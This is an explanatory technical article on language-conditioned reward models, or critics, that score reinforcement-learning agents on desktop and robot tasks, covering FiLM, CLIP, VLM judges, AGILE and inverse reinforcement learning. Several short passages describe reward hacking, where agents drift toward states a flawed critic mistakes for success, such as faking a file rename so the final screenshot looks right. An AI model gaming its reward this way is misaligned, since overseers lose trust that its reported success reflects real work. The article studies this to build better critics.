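# Language-conditioned reward models for goal-directed reinforcement learning agents

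## What is a language-conditioned reward model, and why use one?

A language-conditioned reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an instruction in ordinary language and a record of an agent's behaviour, such as images, and returns a score for how well the behaviour satisfies the instruction. An agent in training can use that score as its reward. Deep-learning versions appeared around 2018 in small simulated worlds, and researchers have since built them for robots and for software agents that operate a computer through its screen. The shorter name for such a model is "critic", but it is different from the critic in actor-critic algorithms, which is a value function (explained below).

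### Reinforcement learning on a desktop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Suppose a user tells an agent on a desktop computer to "rename draft.txt to final.txt". At each step the agent receives an observation, here a screenshot, and its policy chooses an action, such as a mouse click or a keystroke. The computer responds, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the agent stops or runs out of steps. The record of observations and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around this loop, with 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu system. Its agents send mouse and keyboard commands, plus special actions to declare the task finished or impossible.

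What makes this learning is the reward, a number that arrives after an action. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over the whole attempt. The quantity it tries to raise is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) a discount rate between 0 and 1. Say the agent gets a reward of 1 when the file has its new name and 0 before that, with γ = 0.9. If the rename takes five actions, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the agent wanders through menus and needs ten, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. So discounting favours the shorter route without anyone having to describe it. A value function estimates the return that a given policy can still expect from a given state.

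The agent sees the screen, which shows only part of the computer's state. This is called partial observability. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a paper on how computer-use agents recover from mistakes, splits the state into a hidden component and an observation, and lets the policy choose its action from the whole history of observations and actions. In the rename task, a file manager that hides extensions will show "final" whether the file is final.txt or final.pdf. An agent could also delete draft.txt and create an empty final.txt, and the last screenshot might still look correct. *OpenComputer* (2026), which describes a training environment for desktop agents, notes that many success conditions in software are part of the application's internal state and never appear in a screenshot.

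### Why the reward is the hard part

Traditionally, a programmed checker supplies the 1 or 0 by inspecting the environment after the attempt. For the rename, a few lines of code can check that final.txt exists, draft.txt does not, and the contents match the original. But those lines can't check whether the agent followed a different instruction, such as making a heading bold or deleting the cookies from one shopping site.

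Xie and colleagues used 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks. Writing and examining the evaluation took about two person-hours per task, and some checks required reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account information in an email program. *PC-Agent* (2025) used human evaluators to score 79 subtasks across eight Windows applications because separate scripts were judged impractical. Human evaluation is workable for a test of 25 instructions, but reinforcement learning may need a verdict on many thousands of attempts.

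The same instruction can also describe many different end states. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, with stray blue blocks around it. A hand-written reward has to accept all of these arrangements and nothing else, so its designer must in effect write a full interpreter of the instruction language for that environment. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this feasible but onerous for simple languages. For unrestricted natural language, it amounts to solving language understanding first.

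Programmed checkers are the best available standard for computer tasks, but they are still wrong fairly often. By July 2025 users had reported about 300 faults in the OSWorld benchmark, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change that line's spacing or leave it alone, but the original answer key did not allow for both. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, an outside review of the benchmark, estimates that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, including checkers that are too strict or too lax.

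Checking whether a task has succeeded is harder for robots in one respect, because a program can't query the state of a kitchen as it can a file system. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduces a dataset and a benchmark for robot critics, calls reward modelling a key bottleneck for real-world reinforcement learning.

### What a critic computes

A critic replaces the checker with a learned function

R(instruction, observations) → a number, usually between 0 and 1.

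*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) defines the ideal version of this function for desktop agents as one that takes the instruction and the complete sequence of states and actions and returns a score from 0 to 1. A real critic has to approximate this score from what it can observe, which is a single image for some critics and a whole video for others, so the partial observability described above affects it too. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a robotics paper, the critic's score for the current image and task description replaces r in the discounted return, and the rest of the learning procedure is unchanged.

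The number can be a success score, which indicates whether the goal has been met, or a progress score, which measures how far along the task is. Rewards also differ in when they arrive. Sparse reward comes only at success or at the end of the attempt. For example, in *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive desktop tasks, the agent gets 1 at the final step if it has completed the task and 0 otherwise. Dense reward comes at every step or nearly every step. Progress scores usually go with dense reward, but Xie and colleagues' checkers return a single score at the end, which can be a fraction if the task is partly finished.

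A faultless attempt at the rename takes five actions. If each action earns a fifth of the progress, and the attempt ends when the file has its new name, the numbers run like this:

| State of the attempt | Success score | Progress score | Value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done yet | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Agent right-clicks draft.txt | 0 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Agent chooses "Rename" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
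| Agent selects the old name | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Agent types final.txt | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Agent presses Enter | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dense column is attractive because an untrained agent clicking at random will almost never rename a file. A sparse reward therefore gives it nothing to learn from for a very long time, while a progress score rewards its first right-click. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-guided robot manipulation, describes sparse rewards as simple to define but slow to learn from, and dense rewards as better guides that demand a lot of engineering for each task. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) adds that a hand-designed dense reward usually depends on exact state information that exists only in simulation. A critic that could estimate progress from a camera image would need neither the per-task engineering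 nor the exact state information.

### What a critic is not

The last column of the table shows the value function for a policy that makes no mistakes. When final.txt has been typed but Enter has not been pressed, the value is at its peak because the reward is one keystroke away, while the success score is still 0. After Enter is pressed, the success score rises and the value falls to 0 because no reward is left to collect. Value also depends on the policy. One that tends to press Escape at the wrong moment has a lower value in the same state, whereas a fixed critic gives the same screenshots the same score whatever policy produced them.

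A language-conditioned policy is easier to distinguish from a reward model than a critic is. Like a critic, it takes an instruction and an observation as input, but it outputs an action. The simplest way to train one by imitation is behavioural cloning, in which people record demonstrations and the policy learns to match the demonstrator's action at each recorded moment. This training uses no reward. The resulting policy may be able to rename a file, but it provides no way to check whether another agent has renamed one.

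The closest alternative to a language-conditioned reward model is a language model that writes the reward as code. Yao and colleagues describe two well-known systems that do this for robots. Text2Reward prompts a language model to turn a goal into a Python reward function. Eureka generates many such functions, trains policies on them, and uses the policies' performance to guide the next round of revisions. Policies trained on Text2Reward's code matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards on simulated manipulation tasks. But the code needs the simulator's privileged state, such as the exact position of each object, which a camera does not supply.

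On a computer that objection is much weaker, because code can query files and databases directly. The evidence so far on whether models write good checkers is mixed. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write checkers for 222 agent tasks and ran them on 4,993 hidden test cases. The checkers rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On tasks that depend on an agent's interactions with an environment or the state it leaves behind, which are the closest to the rename, average acceptance of valid solutions was 27.7%. In one banking task, the model's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless read-only query that the task allowed, so its checker rejected all nine correct solutions.

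*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) improved a coding agent's checker by giving the agent a list of the evidence the checker would later receive, a library of domain rules and a short set of writing principles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the official verdicts rose from 0.56 to 0.79 on a set of customer-service tasks and from 0.34 to 0.47 on a set of command-line tasks. The second result is the fairer test, since the team had developed the method on the customer-service tasks. Zhang and colleagues also see an advantage in using code, because when a model delivers the verdict itself, as a critic does, the verdict inherits that model's biases.

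### The "what" and the "how"

Critics and generated code both save labour, so on that basis the choice between them depends on price and accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues had a further reason to use critics. An agent given an instruction has to learn what must be true at the end and how to bring it about. In their design, the critic learns the first by recognising goal states, and the policy learns the second by acting. They expected the critic's knowledge to generalise more strongly, so that a critic trained once could be used to train or retrain policies elsewhere.

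*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara et al., 2019) argues for language-conditioned rewards with the example of a robot told to "go to the fruit bowl". A detector that recognises fruit bowls in the robot's camera images would work as a reward in any house. A policy needs a different route in each house, and if it maps the words directly to movements, it must both interpret the instruction and navigate correctly in a building it has never seen. Similarly, the steps for renaming a file differ between Windows, macOS and a terminal, but the goal in all three is a folder containing the same document, now named final.txt instead of draft.txt.

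This is a testable hypothesis about how learned models generalise, and it could be false. If it is true, then when a critic and a policy trained on the same data are moved to a new setting, a new policy trained there against the old critic will do better than the old policy. Bahdanau and colleagues were the first to test this, in a small world of coloured blocks.

One reason for doubt is that the reward model also has to generalise. A model trained on only one file manager may give the wrong rewards in another, and one trained to detect fruit bowls may accept a bowl of onions. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the new policy is trained in the new setting and the old one is not. Fu and colleagues concede that a ready-made policy may be the better choice when there is no time for more reinforcement learning or when trial and error would be unsafe. For example, an agent that learns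 to rename files by practising on someone's real documents is likely to lose some of them.

Some instructions also can't be separated into what to do and how to do it. "Rename the file using only the keyboard" restricts how the agent acts, and an image of the final folder can't show whether the agent complied. Bahdanau and colleagues used only commands that specify a set of end states. A reward model for wider use must also evaluate the trajectory.

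### How a critic can be wrong

A critic makes a false positive when it rewards a failed attempt, such as the one where the agent deleted draft.txt and made an empty final.txt. It makes a false negative when it withholds reward from a successful attempt. For example, an agent might rename the file by typing a command in a terminal, and a critic that has learned to look for a file-manager window might score the attempt at 0.

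Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of rewarded attempts that truly succeeded, and recall is the share of true successes that the critic rewarded. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at the rename and 40 succeed. The critic rewards 28 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Its recall is 28 out of 40, or 70%, and its precision is 28 out of 34, or about 82%. (The acceptance rates that Yin and colleagues report for generated checkers are recall figures, averaged over tasks.)

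A false negative keeps the agent from learning from a success, while a false positive rewards a failure. Since training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, false positives can lead the agent to drift towards whatever the reward model mistakes for success, which is known as reward hacking. *RoboReward* warns that even small reward errors can meaningfully affect how much a policy improves.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, so a single accuracy figure for a critic is hard to interpret. If the same critic, which rewards 70% of successes and 10% of failures, judges a beginner that succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, it will reward 14 successes and 98 failures. Its precision falls from 82% to 12.5%, at the stage of training when the agent has the most to learn.

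## How does a critic turn an instruction and an observation into a score?

A critic combines an instruction, such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks", with an observation, such as a 56 × 56 pixel colour image stored as 9,408 numbers, and outputs a single number, the score. Neural networks first convert each input into features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as a colour, an edge or the meaning of a word. Critics differ mainly in where they combine the features of the instruction with those of the image, and in how they compute the score.

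### Letting the instruction adjust the image features

In the block-world critic of Bahdanau and colleagues, the instruction changes how the network processes the image. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The instruction then rescales these maps by feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, a technique from Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*. In Bahdanau and colleagues' version, each layer computes

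h = ReLU((1 + γ) ⊙ features + β)

Here γ and β each contain one number per feature map, ⊙ multiplies each map by its own number, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0.

Suppose one feature map responds to red and another to blue, and at some position their values are 0.8 and 0.6. For an instruction about red blocks, the network might compute γ = (1, −1) and β = (0, 0). The red value becomes (1 + 1) × 0.8 = 1.6 and the blue value (1 − 1) × 0.6 = 0, so later layers receive only the red signal at that position. β can also act as a threshold. If γ is 0 and β is −0.7 for both maps, the red value becomes 0.1, while the blue value becomes −0.1, which ReLU sets to 0.

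The sentence determines γ and β. An LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, compresses the instruction into a vector s, and each layer then computes

γ = W₁s + b₁ and β = W₂s + b₂

where the W's and b's are weights learned in training. After five such layers, max-pooling keeps the largest value in each map and discards its position, which suits an instruction that allows the L to be anywhere. A small final network turns these values into the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

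FiLM is efficient because it needs only two numbers per feature map, whatever the image size. It applies the same multiplier everywhere in the image, but the network can still exclude an irrelevant region by turning down every feature that region contains. Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on questions about rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and found that the answers depended mostly on the regions around the objects being asked about.

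"Put a red circle north of a blue square" is harder, because both colours matter and each has to go with the right shape. For such instructions Bahdanau and colleagues used a neural module network, which builds a different network for each sentence out of one module per word:

north(red(circle(image)), blue(square(image)))

The circle module processes the image features and passes its output to the red module. A parallel branch does the same for the blue square, and the north module combines the two outputs. Each module is a convolution followed by FiLM. All modules share the convolution weights, but each word has its own γ and β, so any new instruction containing "red" can reuse that word's module. Someone has to supply the tree, however. Bahdanau and colleagues knew it in advance because they generated their instructions from a simple grammar. A sentence typed by a user comes without a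 tree, but the LSTM version can still process it.

More recent critics keep FiLM but combine it with ready-made encoders. FiLM uses the instruction to compute only a scale and a shift, whereas cross-attention, the usual alternative, uses it to compute matrices for a matrix multiplication. Krack and colleagues pass two camera images through a frozen vision model with 21 million parameters and the goal through a frozen text model. They train only a small network that combines the two models' outputs, using FiLM in three of its layers. Their critic is small enough to run at every step of training. Its score has no fixed range, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

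The observation can be a list of numbers instead of an image. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) apply FiLM to 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of a robot's gripper, a table, a laptop and a person. For "stay away from the laptop", the ideal γ would switch off the table's coordinates. But they warn that a language-conditioned reward model can still rely on irrelevant parts of the state. Training has to find a useful γ, such as the (1, −1) in the example above, and may fail to do so.

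### Comparing an image with a sentence

A critic can also process the image and the instruction separately and compare them only at the end. The standard model for this is CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One encoder turns an image into a vector v, and another turns a sentence into a vector t of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The score is their cosine similarity,

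score = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), an image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.6.

The scores are meaningful only because of how Radford and colleagues trained the encoders. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step computes the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, which gives an N × N table. The N entries on the diagonal are real pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. For each image, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) treats the N texts as answers to a multiple-choice question and penalises the encoders for putting probability on the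 wrong ones. It does the same for each text over the N images, and averages the two results. This is called contrastive learning. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each table has more than a billion entries.

The team had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, which was much slower. Matching whole captions is easier, but the encoder can do it with less detail. To pick the right caption out of thousands of unrelated ones, it has to represent that a picture shows a robot on its knees, but it has little need to represent whether the robot is 60% or 80% of the way down. *Yuheng* (2026), a paper on progress models for robots, notes that embedding distances often lack a calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and degrade when the viewpoint or lighting changes. Such a critic can detect a broad match between a scene and a description. It is likely to miss fine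 detail such as the file extension, because the image encoder compresses the picture before the instruction has any influence, and no later comparison can recover what the compression loses.

The advantage of comparing embeddings is that it takes little computation. The sentence's embedding doesn't depend on the image, so it can be computed once and reused throughout training. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) store the agent's observations and encode them in batches. Each reward then takes one pass through the image encoder and one cosine similarity. (They also describe an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence about the neutral scene.) Still, they spread the rendering and image encoding over four GPUs, while the learning updates needed only one.

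### Asking a model whether the task is done

A generative VLM takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts the image into vectors, roughly one per patch, and processes them in the same network as the words, so it can use particular parts of the image to answer a question. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) used this to treat success detection as visual question answering. It showed the model what happened, asked whether the agent had completed the instruction, and turned the answer into a reward.

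The simplest method is to read the score from text the model writes. *Large Reward Models* fine-tunes VLMs to answer in a fixed format, which a parser converts into a score. Separate prompts cover success, progress, and which of two frames is further along. For the comparison, the model writes a short description of the physical difference before it answers +1, −1 or 0. This is meant to base the answer on the objects in the task rather than on changes in pixels. Writing takes time, though, because a language model needs another computation for every token, which is a word or a piece of one.

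A written yes or no also discards information. A VLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it outputs one, but the most likely answer is "yes" whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.99. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that its critic's written answers were too optimistic, so it counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. A higher threshold reduces false positives but can also reject successes the model is unsure about.

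In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give a VLM the video so far and a statement that the robot has completed the task, then use the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the answer "True" as the score. If that probability goes from 0.02 to 0.5 to 0.9 during an attempt, the score goes from −3.9 to −0.7 to −0.1. They prefer this to asking for a percentage because language models are poorly calibrated when they produce precise numbers.

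The probability that a task is finished measures success rather than progress. If the task is to rename something, a perfect judge would output 0 until the agent presses Enter. Token probability works as a progress score only if the model's uncertainty happens to fall gradually as the task advances.

### Adding an output for the score

A developer with access to a VLM's internals can get a score without having the model generate text. Just before the model chooses a word, its internal state is a long vector, and a small added network called a head can map that vector directly to a score. *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025) similarly adapts the VLM VILA to score a whole trajectory instead of replying in text. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts a raw output x into a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.95.

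One model can have several heads. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for robots that has a special token after each video frame. From this token, one head estimates progress and another estimates success. The progress head assigns probabilities to ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the progress score is the average of the interval centres, weighted by probability. If the intervals centred at 0.65 and 0.75 each have a probability of one half, the score is 0.7.

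A single score trained only to rank states, such as Krack and colleagues', has no natural threshold for success, and they describe adding a success head as promising. A head produces its output without generating text and can register small changes. But its weights start out random, so it needs training data. It also can't be added to a model available only through a company's interface, while a question in plain text works with or without access to the model's weights.

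### The choice of input

All of these designs can judge only what is in their input. The table applies the main options to the rename.

| Input | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state at a time | A folder that now shows final.txt | How the file got there | One image per score |
| Final frame only | The same, once | Everything before the end | One image per attempt |
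| Frames before and after an action | Whether the action helped or undid something | Whether the whole task is finished | Two images per score |
| Sequence of frames | The deletion of draft.txt on the way | Events between the sampled frames | Many images per score |
| Frames and actions | Whether the agent used only the keyboard | Anything absent from both, such as the file's contents | The same, plus the action record |

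Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately had their critic score single states. Their method was inspired by generative adversarial imitation learning, which scores pairs of states and actions and so rewards an agent for behaving as the demonstrator did. Leaving out the actions avoids this, and also lets the same critic work for agents with different controls. A critic that takes mouse clicks as input is of little use for an agent that types commands.

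Partial observability is a particular problem for critics that score a single state. Krack and colleagues use two cameras to reduce occlusion, but note that their critic still can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. A critic that has memory or sees the whole trajectory could use earlier evidence.

Comparing two frames makes a setback easier to notice, but the critic must then combine these comparisons into an overall estimate of progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, warn that errors can accumulate in the process. If each comparison overstates progress by 0.02, on a scale where 1 means finished, and the critic adds up the results, an agent that does nothing for 50 steps will appear to have finished the task.

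*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the input format affects the same model's judgments. The experiment tested how well seven general-purpose VLMs detected losses of progress in videos of real robots, shown either as pairs of frames or as whole sequences. With pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% of the losses, and 33% of the losses it reported were real. With sequences, it detected only 24%, but 74% of those it reported were real. The other six models shifted in the same direction. The two formats also require different kinds of answers, so the added context may not explain the whole gap.

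More cameras help only if the critic can use them. In the same study, extra views improved all five tested critics that had a separate input for each camera, but did not improve one that received the views tiled into a single picture. A more worrying problem for training is that when the view showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that judged pairs of frames still reported progress. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient.

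### Scoring during the attempt or afterwards

A critic that takes a sequence as input can score each moment using only the frames up to that point, which is called causal scoring, or it can score them after the whole video is finished. Causal scoring lets the system stop an attempt as soon as it has succeeded or clearly failed, but it takes more computation to score every step. If the critic processes the video again from the beginning at each step of a 100-step attempt, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 frames, compared with 100 if it processes the finished video once.

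Sampling frames reduces computation. Robometer uses eight frames per query, always including the first and the current one, so scoring the same attempt requires processing at most 800 frames. *VLAW* reduces each trajectory to 16 frames. Either critic can miss an event between its samples, such as a confirmation box that appears for one frame, and long screen recordings make this problem worse.

Scoring a step afterwards lets the critic use evidence that didn't exist when the agent took it. A grasp that looks secure at step 20 can turn out to be the reason the robot dropped the cup at step 35. *Yuheng* describes FLORA, a model that rates each step's quality in retrospect. Such scores often work for training, since many algorithms update the policy only after collecting complete attempts, but they come too late for a system that has to intervene while the agent is working.

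Hindsight can also enter by accident, through a rescaling step. To plot progress on a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues subtract the lowest score in an episode and divide by the range:

s = (r − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are known only after the attempt ends, so the rescaled score is used for evaluation and plots, and the raw score is used during an attempt. The rescaled score would also be a poor reward, because a failed attempt whose raw score rises from −5 to −4 ends at 1, just like a successful one that rises from −5 to −0.1.

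## Can a critic learn what instructions mean from examples of finished tasks?

A critic's network must be trained on examples before it can represent what an instruction means. In 2018 nobody had a large collection of scored attempts, but people could supply pictures of finished tasks, each with a description such as "an L of red blocks" or "a red circle north of a blue square." Bahdanau and colleagues trained their critic on such pictures, using a method they called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples).

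### Goal states as positives, the agent's states as negatives

A classifier needs examples of both answers. AGILE takes its positives from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with goal states. Its negatives come from the agent in training. Every state the agent produces while following an instruction goes into a buffer, paired with that instruction and labelled as a failure. The critic and the policy learn at the same time, and the critic's training reduces the cross-entropy loss

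L = average over negatives of [−log(1 − D(c, s))] + average over positives of [−log D(c, g)]

where D is the critic's probability that a state satisfies instruction c, s is a state from the agent and g is a goal state from the dataset. If the critic gives a goal state a probability of 0.9, the penalty is only 0.11. The same 0.9 for a state with a failure label costs 2.30. The policy, meanwhile, gets its reward of 1 at each step where D is above 0.5.

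Labelling everything the agent does as a failure is nearly correct at first, because an untrained agent almost never builds anything. It also gives some protection against reward hacking. If the agent finds a state that earns reward without completing the task, that state enters the buffer and the critic learns to reject it.

### When the agent starts to succeed

The labels go wrong as the policy improves, because the buffer then fills with correct Ls that carry a failure label. Each training batch contains equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the output that minimises the loss for a given state is

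D = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

where p⁺ is that state's share of the positives and p⁻ its share of the negatives. Suppose the agent has found one way to build the L and always builds it in the same corner. If that arrangement makes up 1 in 1,000 positives and 100 in 1,000 negatives, the best output is about 0.01. The critic stops rewarding a correct L, and the policy gets worse.

Bahdanau and colleagues rank the agent's states by the critic's own score, discard the highest on the assumption that most of them are successes, and use the rest as negative examples. They got their best results by discarding 75%. So many states can be successes because episodes last 30 steps, and an agent that finishes in 8 steps and then leaves the blocks alone spends the other 22, or 73% of the episode, in a goal state. When they kept more of the negatives, the agent learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to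 200 million steps. If they discard too many, they also lose near misses, such as an L with one block out of place, because these score highly too. Without them, the critic makes more false positives.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the bad labels reduce performance. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it, and a similar adversarial method without the discarding rule. As a diagnostic test, they used the simulator to remove the agent's successful attempts from the negative examples and changed nothing else. With about 2,000 demonstrations of instructions like "go to the yellow key", the agent's success rate rose from 52.3% to 99.5%.

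Outside a simulator nobody can filter the buffer this way, so they instead paired each of the agent's attempts with a different instruction, drawn at random. An attempt to reach the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", even if the agent reached the key. The critic might identify some of these pairs without using the agent's behaviour, for example when the instruction names an object that isn't in the room, so they also trained a second output to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The combination reached 98.9% on the same task. On harder instructions, such as "put the green ball next to the red key", it reached 98.2%, compared with 26.9% for the plain method and 66.7% for the simulator's filter.

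Another option is to treat the agent's states as unlabelled, as *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) proposes. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes out a loss of this kind:

L = η · avg over successes [−log D] + avg over unlabelled [−log(1 − D)] − η · avg over successes [−log(1 − D)]

where η is the assumed share of successes in the unlabelled data. If η is 0.4, the middle term penalises high scores on all the unlabelled states, and the last term refunds 40% of the penalty that known successes would incur. No data goes to waste, but someone has to choose η, and the 2020 method simply sets it to 0.5. An agent in training goes from almost no successes to mostly successes, so no fixed value stays right for long. AGILE's fixed discard rate has the same weakness.

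### How well AGILE worked

The test world was a 5 × 5 grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours, which the agent could pick up and move. The main task had 990 instructions about spatial relations. The team used "north of" to mean the cell immediately above, rather than anywhere above, and the critic had to infer this from the goal states.

For comparison, the team also programmed the true reward. The AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and the best agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.9%. The latter was also trained to predict from replayed moments whether a reward was about to arrive. Without this extra training, an agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly than the AGILE agent.

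Surprisingly, the learned reward worked better than the true one. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the critic's early mistakes helped. Its false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, so the agent was rewarded for rough attempts. The standard rose as the critic improved, and its accuracy eventually peaked at 99.5%. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

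The team also held out 10% of the instructions during training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. The held-out instructions recombined familiar words, so the result shows that the critic could interpret new combinations of colour, shape and relation, but not that it could interpret new words. These results come from the neural module network, which needs each sentence's structure in advance. The LSTM version reached 97.5% on the full set.

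The method needed a lot of examples for such a small world. The agent reached 60% with 8,000 goal states, and its best performance required more than 100,000, or roughly 100 per instruction.

A second task was closer to the intended use, because the team never wrote a reward function for it. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake". The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct end states in total, and the critic trained on 100,000 of them, or about 0.03%. The team ran the training ten times, picked the run in which the agent scored highest according to its own critic, and judged 200 final arrangements by eye. The agent got 58% right overall. It got 92% right when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, and 24% when the grid also held four of another colour. When it failed, it tended to move towards the right shape and then get stuck on the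 extra blocks. This suggests that the failures came more from the policy than from the critic, but nobody could measure the critic's accuracy on this task without a true reward function.

### A test of the "what" and the "how"

To test whether knowledge of what an instruction means generalises better than knowledge of how to carry it out, Bahdanau and colleagues trained an agent and a critic as usual and then made all red squares immovable. Most instructions were still possible, since an agent that can't put the red square north of the blue circle can put the blue circle south of the red square. But success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the critic and trained the policy further in the changed world, and success rose to 69.3%.

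Retraining against the old critic worked better than keeping the old policy, as the hypothesis predicts, and recovered 17 of the 46 lost percentage points. But the test was easy for the critic because a finished arrangement looks the same whether or not the blocks can move, so it never had to judge an unfamiliar kind of image. The team also didn't retrain an agent on the true reward in the changed world, so the remaining shortfall could come from the critic's errors or from the difficulty of the new task.

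### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Fu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the critic had to work in houses that its training data didn't include. They trained it by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. Their version assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a trajectory with 2 more units of reward is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Each training step changes the reward network's weights in the direction

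Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ*(s, a)) ∇r(s, a)

where the sum runs over states s and actions a, ρ_demo is how often the demonstrator takes that action in that state, and ρ* is how often the best policy under the current reward would. If demonstrators stop at the fruit bowl and the current best policy walks past it, the step raises the reward for stopping there. When the two behave alike, the terms cancel and learning stops.

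Calculating ρ* takes the most computation, because every training step requires the best policy for a reward that has just changed. Fu and colleagues calculated ρ* exactly, using a complete map of each house. Once trained, the critic doesn't need the map and takes only the command and four views from where the agent is standing, with every pixel already labeled by object.

The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with ten demonstrations per task. Each command had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The table gives success rates when the exact planner also chose the actions at test time, except in the first two rows, where a learned policy chose them.

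| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial critic with exact planner | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Critic trained directly on true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Behavioural cloning kept about a fifth of its success rate in new houses, while the inverse reinforcement learning critic kept more than half. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the immovable squares, because the critic had to recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms. AGILE's low scores are weaker evidence about its critic, because AGILE had to train its policy by trial and error, and that policy solved no task that involved moving an object. The adversarial critic with the exact planner is the fairer comparison. It matched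 inverse reinforcement learning on the training tasks but fell behind in new houses.

However, a robot in a new house has no exact planner. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, slightly below cloning. Exploration was part of the problem, since DQN reached only 9.2% even with the critic trained on true rewards. They then gave DQN extra rewards, calculated from the map, that steered it towards the goal. Success rose to 57.5% with the critic trained on true rewards, but only to 14.9% with the one from inverse reinforcement learning. The latter's reward was noisy, with small bumps scattered around the house. An exact planner ignores these bumps because it takes the large reward at the goal into account, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet learns from them. The critic could still identify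 the goal in new houses, but ordinary reinforcement learning could hardly use its reward.

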